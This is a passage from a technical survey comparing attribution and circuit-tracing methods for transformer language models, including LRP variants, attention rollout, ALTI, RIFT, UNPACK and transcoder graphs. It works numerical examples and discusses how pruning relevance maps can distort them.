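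This is good evidence for the normalisation, activation and product rules, but it doesn't help choose between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. The researchers used ordinary gradients for attention, so their version doesn't preserve total relevance there. They also scored individual activations, and an estimate can get a hidden state's overall effect right but divide it wrongly among the state's outgoing edges.

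Tan and colleagues ran a test on 60 real failures chosen at random from their four benchmarks. For each one, they ranked the input tokens by relevance and masked them, starting with the most relevant, until the model no longer gave the wrong token the higher score.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
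| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one case, a prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the model wrote a comma. The gradient method gave the most relevance to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods gave more to "not allowed" and "commas". The averages show a clear advantage for LRP over gradients, but the difference between 1.7 and 2.0 tokens is small for 60 cases, and Tan and colleagues call it marginal. The test is also easy to pass, since the model only had to abandon the wrong token, not produce the right one.

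Evidence from larger models comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. It multiplies the state by an average derivative of the final layer's states with respect to the state's own layer, then applies the unembedding matrix. Its lists for early layers are often gibberish. The R-lens, which appeared in August 2026, computes the same derivative with LRP's normalisation, activation and product rules, and again leaves attention unchanged.

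The R-lens's developers compared it with the J-lens by counting how often each lens's top ten tokens included a concept that the model needed but the prompt didn't name, such as "Mars" for "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". Over the first half of the layers, the R-lens did better than the J-lens in every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. The advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

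A readable list could still be misleading, so the developers also tested the lenses on 30 two-step questions by deleting from the hidden states the directions each lens associated with these concepts. Deleting the R-lens's directions reduced accuracy more than deleting the J-lens's in nearly all the models. This result doesn't transfer directly to relevance maps, because the lens averages over many prompts and a map explains only one. But it suggests that errors build up as ordinary gradients pass through many layers, and that the LRP rules still help in models much larger than Qwen2-7B.

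### CP-LRP or AttnLRP?

The tests that compare the two attention rules disagree. Arras and colleagues used about 28,000 sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between a verb and its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They explained the choice between the singular and plural verb, and checked whether the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. These are the shares of sentences in which it was:

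| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is well ahead on Llama but slightly behind on GPT-2. It is also behind on the larger GPT-2 XL, and Arras and colleagues don't know why.

In Achtibat and colleagues' token-replacement test on Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP scored 7.85. The gap was much bigger in their question-answering test on Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model, where the most relevant token fell within the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. But Achtibat and colleagues attribute this gap largely to Mixtral's routing between experts and its gated MLPs, for which AttnLRP also has better rules. On Flan-T5-XL, which has no expert layers, the figures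 were 94% for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP.

CP-LRP does better on a different test, which compares relevance scores with the effect of masking one token at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on BERT-base. On short film-review sentences, the changes in the model's output had a correlation of 0.52 with CP-LRP's scores and 0.22 with AttnLRP's. On longer reviews the two methods were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. The researchers suspect that the softmax rule is responsible, because it relies on the slope at the current inputs and removing a token is a large change. But when they removed tokens cumulatively from the short sentences, AttnLRP's ranking did slightly better than CP-LRP's.

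AttnLRP seems the better default for ranking the input tokens of a Llama-style model. CP-LRP makes more sense for treating edges as shares of a total, or for checking the code with row sums. Switching between them takes a few lines of code, so one can compute both maps and be more cautious about edges that appear in only one.

### Does the order of multiplication matter?

It does, which is awkward for any method that claims to explain what a model computes. You and colleagues take the function x₁·x₂·x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. The result is the same, but the product rule divides it differently:

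| Order | R(x₁) | R(x₂) | R(x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The factor that the program multiplies in last gets half the total. Setting any one of the inputs to zero makes the output zero, so the function itself gives no reason to favor x₁ or x₃.

You et al. then built two small image classifiers with simplified attention that has no softmax, so queries, keys and values can be multiplied in either order. The two networks used different orders but had identical weights and computed the same function, yet their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither set of scores was related to the effect of removing individual pixels, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input, gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the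 removal effects. A method can therefore give equivalent networks the same scores and still be inaccurate.

How much this matters for a relevance map depends on the model. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a program can't simply reorder them, as You and colleagues acknowledge. CP-LRP also never splits relevance between attention weights and values. AttnLRP's product rule already covers products of several factors, and applying it to all three numbers in a single step gives 8 to each.

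The usual rules are harder to justify for gated MLPs. With SiLU, the gated output is u·x·m(x), where x is the input to SiLU, m(x) is the factor SiLU multiplies it by, and u is the second set of values. The usual rules treat m(x) as a constant and split the relevance equally between u and x. Treating all of x·m(x) as a constant and giving all the relevance to u would conserve the total equally well, so conservation doesn't determine which rule is right. A published map should therefore include the exact rules that produced it. Comparing two maps is safest when the same code produced both.

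### Relevance that belongs to a position

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman et al., 2025) argues that LRP methods for Transformers have overlooked positional encoding, which gives a model information about word order. If a model picks the first item on a list because it comes first, the usual rules can assign relevance only to the token in that position, not to the position itself.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. If an entry of the embedding is 3 and the matching entry of the position vector is 1, the linear rule splits a relevance of 8 into 6 for the token and 2 for the position. A method that reports only the token's share loses the 2, which breaks conservation. This affects a relevance map only if its source layer is the token embeddings alone. In later layers, the hidden state already contains the position vector, so the edges include its share.

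Llama and Qwen models use rotary encoding instead, which rotates every query and key by angles that depend on the position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one factor of a product and assign it half of the relevance that reaches the rotated queries and keys. They collect this positional relevance separately in every layer. Their approach needs a method such as AttnLRP, because CP-LRP passes no relevance to the queries and keys.

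They report that adding positional relevance clearly improved on AttnLRP in tests on text and image models, including LLaMA 3, and that positional relevance alone sometimes beat existing methods. But they sum only the positive contributions to get each token's final score. A contrastive map needs the negative ones too, because they mark evidence for the alternative token. One could probably keep the signs and give each row of the map an extra column for positional relevance, so that an edge to the first item would no longer include credit for its place in the list.

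## Other ways to score links between positions

A relevance map depends on the score being explained. If we contrast "barking" with "walking" instead of "crying", the entries change, even though the model processes the prompt in the same way. Many other methods fill a similar table of positions against positions without using a score. Their entries describe how much each position's vector feeds into another's. The same table applies to every possible output, so it can't explain why the model preferred one token to another.

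### Multiplying attention matrices

The best-known score-free method is attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020). It needs only the attention weights from one run. For each layer, one averages the weights over all heads to get a matrix W, then adds the residual stream with equal weight:

M = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

The identity matrix I links every position to itself. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives a table of links between the first and last layers.

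As an example, take the attention weights from the three-position example and use them in two successive layers. In both layers, the rows of M are [1, 0, 0], [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.25, 0.125, 0.625]. Three routes lead from position 1 at the bottom to position 3 at the top:

- through position 1: 1 × 0.25 = 0.25
- through position 2: 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.03
- through position 3: 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.16

Rollout adds up the routes from each position, which gives position 1 a share of 0.44, position 2 a share of 0.17, and position 3 itself a share of 0.39. Position 1 has the largest share because it has more routes, although the single route from position 3 is stronger than any one of them.

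Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and the score being explained. In the original example, the edge from position 2 to itself had a relevance of −1.5 because the state there contributed negatively to the score. Rollout gives that edge 0.75 for every score, and its entries are never negative. The equal weighting is also questionable. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of an attention block's output comes from other positions in models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. The share was considerably less than half.

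Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model they had trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Rollout's final-layer scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But this model had no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder, where positions cannot attend to later ones, rollout would favour the earliest tokens. They expected the same of attention flow, their second method, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between two positions.

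### Measuring vectors instead of weights

Later methods measure the vectors that attention moves. If the attention weights and normalisation are held fixed, the output y of an attention block at one position is the sum of a bias and one vector for each source position (T₁, T₂, ...). *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring each source position's contribution by the length of its weighted vector. This avoids overrating a position when a head puts a large weight on its tiny value vector. However, length doesn't capture direction, so it can't show when two long vectors cancel.

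*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, which scores each vector by how close it lies to y. It measures distance by adding up absolute differences, because a few dimensions of a hidden state often have huge values that would dominate if squared. ALTI then multiplies the tables of successive layers, as rollout does.

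To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose that two source positions contribute T₁ = (3, 1) and T₂ = (−1, 1), so that y = (2, 2). The table below also includes value zeroing, which compares the output with and without each source's value vector. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values.

| Method | Entry for source j, before rescaling | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
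| Vector length | length of T_j | 69% | 31% |
| ALTI | max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T_j‖₁) | 100% | 0% |
| Value zeroing | cosine distance between y and y − T_j | 90% | 10% |
| Relevance, if the score is the first number in y | T_j · (1, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Relevance, if the score is the second number in y | T_j · (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Source 2 lowers one score and contributes half of the other, so a table that doesn't depend on the score can't be correct for both. ALTI assigns source 2 zero relevance in both cases, because T₂ is as far from y as the zero vector is.

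Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), is closer to an experiment than the other two. It sets a source position's value vector to zero in every head, recomputes the layer, including the MLP, and records the cosine distance between each position's old and new outputs. The keys and queries stay the same, so the attention weights don't shift to other positions as they would if the token were removed. The residual stream still carries each position's own state, so a position's link to itself measures only what it contributes to its own output through attention.

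The paper tested value zeroing only on models that read in both directions, using sentences with a hidden word whose form depended on one other word. In BERT, value zeroing gave the word that determined the form more weight across all layers than the other score-free methods did, while raw attention did worse than random numbers. The test has the same limitation as Yin and Neubig's, which used the same collection of sentences.

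The vector-length approach originally covered only the attention block. An MLP works within one position, but it can still change the table, because its input already mixes contributions from several positions and it may amplify some more than others. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the MLP. It applied integrated gradients to the activation function, starting from zero, which splits the function's output exactly among the source positions. The tables before and after the MLP had an average rank correlation of 0.79 in BERT-base and 0.85 in GPT-2. In early layers, the MLPs strengthened links within words and set phrases, such as "soap" and "opera". The residual stream and normalisation around each MLP partly cancelled its effect, so leaving MLPs out probably distorts a table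 less than these correlations suggest.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used ALTI's formula to build a graph for a single prediction. They started from the final hidden state at the last position, kept every incoming vector whose share exceeded a threshold, and repeated this from each state they had kept. Building the graphs for 50 prompts from the indirect object identification task took 5 seconds, while an automated search based on patching took 8 minutes. The graphs contained most of the attention heads that earlier patching experiments had identified in GPT-2 small. They also contained heads that were active on almost every prompt. Subtracting the results for control prompts with three different names removed these heads.

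Control prompts were necessary because the graph depends only on the model's activations. For the dog prompt, the graph would be the same whether one wanted to explain "barking" over "crying" or over "walking". The shares are also never negative, so a head that suppresses a word looks like one that promotes it.

The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) draws these graphs interactively. Its developers tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters. For a selected head, it shows the attention weights next to a map of contributions. The contributions add up to the head's importance rather than to one, so the map for an unimportant head is almost blank.

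### A path integral across one layer

Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (LIG), the method of Suzuki and colleagues, handles a whole layer without freezing anything in it. It moves the layer's input states in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and tracks how far the output at one position travels. Let z(a) be the input states at stage a of this path, from a = 0 at the baseline to a = 1, and let F_j be the function that computes the output at position j. The distance travelled is

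D_j(a) = ‖F_j(z(a)) − F_j(z(0))‖₂

where the double bars with a subscript 2 mean the ordinary length of a vector, or L2 norm. The entry for source position i is then

C(j,i) = (z_i(1) − z_i(0)) · ∫₀¹ ∂D_j(a)/∂z_i da

Suzuki and colleagues approximate the integral with 32 steps. Each row adds up to the total distance travelled, apart from approximation error, even though attention and MLPs are nonlinear. With gradient times input, the rows are not guaranteed to add up to this total.

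The L2 norm turns the output vector into the single number that the integral requires, but it treats movement in every direction as equally important. For a linear layer with no bias and a baseline of zeros, the formula reduces to the dot product of T_i with y, divided by the length of y. This is the relevance formula with the output's own direction in place of the gradient g(j). In the example with T₁ = (3, 1) and T₂ = (−1, 1), the entry for source 1 is 2.83 and the entry for source 2 is again 0, regardless of which number in y the model uses later.

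The choice of baseline also changes the table. Every position can start at zero or at the target position's own state. With the second baseline, an entry measures what a source adds beyond another copy of the target. But the target's own state then doesn't change along the path, so its link to itself is zero by construction. Suzuki and colleagues replace that zero with an estimate based on either the zero baseline or the attention weights, and leave the theoretical justification to later work.

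A consistency check of LIG on 1,700 sentences in BERT-base compared two sets of scores. One came from scoring the whole layer, and the other from scoring the attention block and the MLP separately and combining the results head by head. With the target's state as the baseline for attention and for the whole layer, the average distance between the two sets of shares was 0.214. Filling in the missing self-links on the attention side raised it to 0.239, while switching between the two best MLP baselines made almost no difference. The check compares two versions of the same method, so it doesn't establish that either one predicts the effect of changing a hidden state.

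### Keeping only the best route

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, did compare their scores with changes to the input. RIFT uses the same matrices as rollout but treats each entry as the conductance of a wire, which makes the wire's resistance one divided by that entry. The resistance of a route is the sum of the resistances along it. A source position's score is one divided by the resistance of its best route to the last position. In the two-layer example, the scores are:

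| Source position | Rollout | Resistance of best route | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.33 + 8 = 9.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 | 0.31 |

RIFT ranks position 3 first because extra routes don't raise a position's score. In a real model, the number of routes grows very quickly with distance. A model with 28 layers has 28 routes to the last position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back.

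Jin and colleagues used 576 prompts and four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The answer was a letter from a list of made-up records in most prompts and a word from a Wikipedia paragraph in the rest. In each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time, using two different replacements for each, and measured how much the support for the answer changed. They then averaged the sizes of the two changes for each token.

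Across nine datasets, RIFT's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with these effects. The correlations for rollout, attention flow and distance from the end of the prompt never exceeded 0.37. The measurements were noisy, since the effects of two replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did. Attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, which is consistent with Abnar and Zuidema's warning about decoders.

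Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the right record. On the made-up records, a score that only marked which tokens belonged to the relevant record would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Jin and colleagues measured the size of each effect but not its direction, which suits a method that doesn't use the answer. When they included direction, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.47.

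For the token that held the answer, the best route made a single jump in 94% to 100% of prompts: it stayed at the token's own position for some layers, then moved directly to the last position and stayed there. On the made-up records, 87% of the Qwen3 routes jumped at the same depth, layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one.

This suggests where the models read the answer, but the formula itself favours such routes. Staying at a position adds a resistance between 1 and 2 per layer. A jump adds at least 2, and a jump with an attention weight of 0.01 adds 200. A route with two jumps therefore has a low total resistance only if both attention weights are strong. Jin and colleagues treat the layer as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by intervention.

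RIFT can shortlist influential tokens in a few milliseconds per prompt. But it gives only one row of unsigned scores, for the last position, so it can't replace a contrastive relevance map. Gradient times input reached only 0.18 to 0.33 on the made-up records, which fits the problems with plain gradients described earlier. Jin and colleagues didn't test LRP.

### Adding the explained score

ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), ties a table of links computed without an output score to a specific logit. The residual stream is a running total, so if the last normalisation is held fixed, one can split a logit into what each layer added. Each attention block's part can then be split by source position.

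The hidden state at each position mixes several input tokens, and ALTI's table gives the proportion of each. In the paper's example, the states at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so its contribution to the logit is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Subtracting the contributions for two candidate output tokens gives a contrastive explanation.

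After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small prefers "has" to "have" by 3.1 logits, and ALTI-Logit correctly traces this preference to "report". In grammar tests like Yin and Neubig's, ALTI-Logit identified the expected words better than gradient methods or token deletion did. Tracing how the layers mix information between tokens helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction, but on many of the tests the method did about as well without this step.

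ALTI-Logit uses the score only for the last step, into the final position. Suppose a hidden state combines a noun's number from one word with its topic from another, but the score depends only on the number. ALTI-Logit would still divide the credit between both words in ALTI's fixed proportions. In a relevance map, by contrast, the gradient at each target position would ideally give the topic a weight near zero. ALTI-Logit also reports the MLPs' contribution to the logit separately, without assigning it to any input token.

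Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, carry signed credit all the way down. Their method, UNPACK, needs one forward pass and no gradients, and then works backwards through the stored activations:

1. Project every head's output, every MLP's output and the embedding at the last position onto the direction that raises the explained score. This gives each component its initial credit.
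2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read, according to the attention weights and how far each value vector points in the relevant direction.
3. Divide each of those shares among the earlier components that shaped the head's keys, queries and values. The three inputs get a third each.
4. Divide an MLP's credit among its neurons, and then among the earlier components that drove those neurons.
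5. Repeat until all the credit has reached the embeddings or become negligible.

Dividing by the sum of the contributions can become unstable when they nearly cancel. If two components contribute 3 and −2, their sum is 1, so they get 3 and −2 times the credit they are meant to share. To keep the scores within a sensible range, UNPACK doesn't let the divisor fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which here is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The shares become 0.75 and −0.5. They add up to only 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost, and UNPACK's paths don't account for the whole score.

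Chen and colleagues tested whether UNPACK could recover connections that earlier patching experiments had found in GPT-2 small. The task was again indirect object identification, where the model should complete the earlier prompt about Tom and Anna with "Anna". Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others use this to suppress "Tom", and others copy "Anna" to the output. For each connection, they traced credit back from the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads. The induction heads in the table attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

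| Known connection | Median rank of expected heads | How often they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing heads → queries of copying heads | 1 | 100% |
| Repetition-detecting and induction heads → values of suppressing heads | 1 and 2 | 95% and 96% |
| Previous-token heads → keys of induction heads | 3 | 98% |

These results are good, and the signs also make sense. When Chen and colleagues explained the score for "Tom" over "Anna", the first "Tom" received 22% of the positive credit and the second, which triggers the suppression, received only 7%. In control prompts without a repeated name, the name in the same place received 24% when they explained that name's score.

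However, the rankings use knowledge of the answer. They cover only the input (queries, keys or values) that earlier work named. Combining all three gives median ranks of 2 to 4, which is still good. The rankings also leave out MLPs and the first layer's heads, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MLPs and early heads get large scores simply because many paths run through them.

The results also depend heavily on details of the rules. Across six versions of UNPACK, the share of prompts in which "Anna" or its equivalent received the most credit ranged from 1% to 97%. Part of the spread came from the marker at the start of the text, which attracts a lot of attention. Without the marker, the range was 38% to 99%, and all three versions that traced keys, queries and values scored at least 98%. Chen and colleagues chose the best version on this task and then applied it to the same task in five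 Pythia models. That version ranked the right name first on every prompt in the four larger models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. A different task would be a stronger test.

UNPACK links components at particular positions and labels each link with the input it feeds, which gives more detail than a relevance map. AttnLRP also sends relevance to queries and keys, but adds it to the same edge as the other relevance.

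### Features instead of whole hidden states

A hidden state can encode many things at once, and an edge of a relevance map combines them in one number. For example, in the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a strong edge from the position of "Dallas" could appear whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Feature-level attribution graphs are meant to separate these possibilities. They rely on transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder often has at least 32 times as many features as its input has dimensions. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the outputs of later MLPs, which gives sparser graphs but makes it harder to train.

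circuit-tracer, a library by Hanna and colleagues, replaces the MLPs with transcoders and freezes the attention weights and normalisation, so the input to every feature is a linear function of the earlier features and the embeddings. It can therefore compute the direct effect of one feature on another exactly, within the frozen model. This direct effect excludes effects that pass through a third feature, whereas an edge between distant layers in a relevance map includes effects relayed through the layers between them.

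An edge between two features is measured in units of the target feature's input, not of the explained score, so most of the table would be the same for any output. The score determines the edges into the output nodes and which features remain after pruning. Multiplying an edge by the derivative of the score with respect to the target feature's input would give the closest equivalent to an entry in a relevance map.

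In Gemma-2 2B, Hanna and colleagues found a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". To test it, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and strongly activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model's top answer changed from Austin (probability 0.44) to Sacramento (0.30). This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the US state, and a map of whole hidden states couldn't have suggested such a precise experiment.

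The extra detail requires training a transcoder for every MLP in the model, and the set used for this example had 2.5 million features. When Hanna and colleagues released the library in 2025, sets were available for Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. People still had to label and group the features largely by hand. The graphs also become very large. If 50 features were active at each position in each of 28 layers, a 1,000-token prompt would produce 1.4 million feature nodes, compared with 28,000 hidden states. Because the full table would be too big for long prompts, circuit-tracer lets users limit how many nodes it traces from.

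Because these graphs freeze attention, they often miss features whose role is to direct it, as do CP-LRP maps. Transcoders also imitate MLPs imperfectly, so the graph includes an error node for the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction at that position. Error nodes keep this difference in the totals, but they have no interpretation. If much of the credit comes from them, the graph may miss an important mechanism. An edge from an error node at "Dallas" shows only that something at that position and layer mattered, which is roughly what an edge between whole hidden states would show without transcoders.

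## Pruning the map into a circuit

Relevance maps are much smaller than feature graphs, but they are still too dense to draw. Prompts in the instruction-following benchmark that Tan and colleagues used average 54 tokens. A prompt of that length has 1,485 possible edges between two adjacent layers and about 40,000 across a 28-layer model. Pruning makes the map readable but can also change what it appears to show.

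### From table to drawing

Tan and colleagues turn their maps into a circuit in three steps:

1. Drop every hidden state whose relevance is smaller than 0.01 in absolute value.
2. For each pair of layers, keep only the largest edges, ignoring their signs. A global threshold keeps every edge above a fixed size, which is the same for all layers. The per-layer mode keeps the largest edges until they reach a fixed share of the total absolute relevance between the two layers. The study used the per-layer mode with a share of 0.85.
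3. Keep only the hidden states that still have a directed route to the last position in the last layer, where the model makes its prediction, and the surviving edges between them.

The five non-zero entries in the three-position example are 2.5, −1.5, 1, 1 and 0.25. Their absolute values sum to 6.25, so a share of 0.85 requires at least 5.31. The three largest edges total only 5, so the circuit needs a fourth.

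| Setting | Edges kept | Share of absolute relevance | Sum with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 2.5, −1.5, 1, 1, 0.25 | 100% | 3.25 |
| Global threshold of 0.5 | 2.5, −1.5, 1, 1 | 96% | 3 |
| Global threshold of 1 | 2.5, −1.5 | 64% | 1 |
| Per-layer share of 0.85 | 2.5, −1.5, 1, 1 | 96% | 3 |
| Per-layer share of 0.6 | 2.5, −1.5 | 64% | 1 |

The two modes handle ties differently. A global threshold of 1 drops both edges with a value of exactly 1. One of these edges would be enough to reach a per-layer share of 0.75, but the per-layer mode keeps both because they are the same size.

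The two-edge circuit keeps 64% of the absolute relevance but less than a third of the signed total. Pruning also removes the edge of 1 into position 2 of the target layer but keeps the edge of −1.5, so the position seems to contribute −1.5 to the score instead of −0.5.

Step 3 can remove a lot more. Suppose the next map runs from the example's target layer to the model's last layer. Its only non-zero row contains the relevances of the three target states: 0, −0.5 and 3.75. The largest edge makes up 88% of the absolute relevance, so a share of 0.85 drops the edge of −0.5. Position 2 in the middle layer then has no route to the prediction, so step 3 deletes it along with both edges that enter it, including the one of −1.5. Only the edge of 2.5 and one edge of 1 remain in the lower map, and they hold 56% of its absolute relevance, well below the nominal 85%.

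Ferrando and Voita build their graphs backwards from the final state, so they don't need a separate third step. For GPT-2 small, they set their threshold at 3% or 4% of what enters each state.

*DifFRACT* (2026), a circuit-tracing method for diffusion models, typically starts with a graph of about 1,000 nodes and 100,000 edges. It prunes nodes and then edges by their influence on the target. To compute this influence, it expresses each edge as a share of the absolute weight entering its endpoint, multiplies these shares along every route to the target, and adds up the routes. In the example, this would give the edge of −1.5 7% of the total influence, although it has 24% of the absolute relevance in its map, because it enters a state that hardly matters to the last layer.

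### Why arrow counts don't compare across layers

A global threshold works best when relevance has a similar scale in every layer. In the Qwen3-0.6B failures that Tan and colleagues studied, the average relevance of the prediction position grew from 0.66 at the embeddings to 18.85 at the last layer. A threshold that suits the late layers could therefore leave the early ones almost empty.

The per-layer mode avoids this, but the number of arrows then depends on how evenly the relevance is spread, not how much there is. A pair of layers with a single edge of 10 and little else gets one arrow, while a pair with 100 edges of roughly 0.02 each gets about 85, although its total is only 2. A reader could easily conclude that the second pair carries most of the relevance. Drawing arrow widths on one scale for all layers would help, as would printing the total absolute relevance next to each pair.

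Heat maps can have the same problem. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a tutorial for LXT (the LRP library that Tan and colleagues built on), divides each layer's relevances by the layer's largest absolute value. The strongest position in every layer then gets full colour, so the heat map can't show relevance growing with depth.

### Attention sinks

The first token often has far more relevance than any other. It is usually a special marker, such as one for the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the first token received almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a position that attracts attention regardless of its content.

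The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no position holds anything useful to that head (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first position is a natural choice, because every later position can attend to it and none of them can change it.

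Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The marker had the shortest value vector, so by default the head added very little to the residual stream. They argue that attention sinks like this one keep information from mixing too much between positions. Changing one word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", affected the other hidden states much more if they had removed the marker.

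It is less obvious why a sink should have much relevance, since a large weight on a tiny value vector transfers little content. Part of the reason may be that AttnLRP also gives positions relevance for attracting attention. Suppose a head attends to a sink with value 0 and an ordinary position with value 2, and their softmax inputs are 2 and 0 respectively. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.24. If that output is the score being explained, CP-LRP gives all of it to the ordinary position. AttnLRP gives the ordinary position 0.12 through its value and the sink −0.10 through its key. The negative sign makes sense because the sink takes weight away from the only nonzero value.

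Small contributions from many heads can also add up. If every prompt starts with the same marker, the marker's hidden states are the same in every prompt, since they can't depend on later tokens. They then act much like a bias, although how much each head attends to them can still vary.

LXT's developers found negative relevance at the start marker when Llama 3.1 8B completed a sentence about cats and dogs, and suggested that the model might use the marker as a scratch pad. This seems unlikely, because the model can't store information about the prompt at a position before it. Sinks may still be useful, though, as *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that also take images, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

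In their heat maps, Tan and colleagues show special tokens in grey and scale the colours by dividing every other relevance by the largest absolute value among the ordinary tokens. Suppose the special first token has a relevance of 20, "commas" has −2 and "halls" has 1. If the first token set the scale, the two words would get 10% and 5% of full colour and be almost invisible. With the first token excluded, they get 100% and 50%. This makes the map much easier to read, but it hides that the first token's relevance is ten times that of "commas" in absolute value. Full colour also represents a different amount in each heat map, so readers can't compare two of them by eye.

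A token left out of the colour scaling still affects the pruning, because Tan and colleagues' formula counts every non-zero edge towards the share. If the three-position example had a sixth edge, from a sink and with relevance 40, that edge would make up 86% of the absolute relevance, and pruning with a share of 0.85 would delete the other five.

In one of their graphs, for a maths problem, the first token dominates and the edges bypass most of the reasoning in the prompt. They conclude that a bias inside the model caused the error. That may be right, but large sink edges would also cause the reasoning edges to be pruned. Pruning the sink edges separately would show how much relevance the reasoning had.

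### What pruning can hide

Contributions from different dimensions can cancel in a hidden state's relevance, as they can in an edge's. If one dimension contributes 5 and another −5, the total is 0, so step 1 drops the state and all its edges, even though the state could contain strong evidence for both tokens.

One alternative is to add up the absolute values, which gives 10. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) does this for the LRP scores of input tokens. But the absolute total loses the sign, and with thousands of dimensions, small noise could add up to a high total. It might be best to use the absolute total to decide which states to keep and the signed total to label them.

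Many small edges can also outweigh a large one. In the two-edge version of the example, source position 1 has a relevance of 2 but no arrow, because its relevance is split between two edges of 1 and neither is large enough to keep. Position 2 keeps an arrow with a relevance of only −1.25. This is probably a bigger problem in long prompts, where a threshold of 0.1 would remove a hundred edges of 0.05 that add up to 5.

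In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weaker edges matter in 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They adapted Ferrando and Voita's method to rank edges by the size of the vector each one carries, then ran the models with only the strongest edges. On 5,000 short Wikipedia passages, the smallest circuits reproduced the models' output probabilities very poorly. The error fell roughly linearly as the circuits grew, so there was no obvious size at which to stop. In OLMo2-7B, circuits with about 30% of the edges were enough to recover at least the most likely token.

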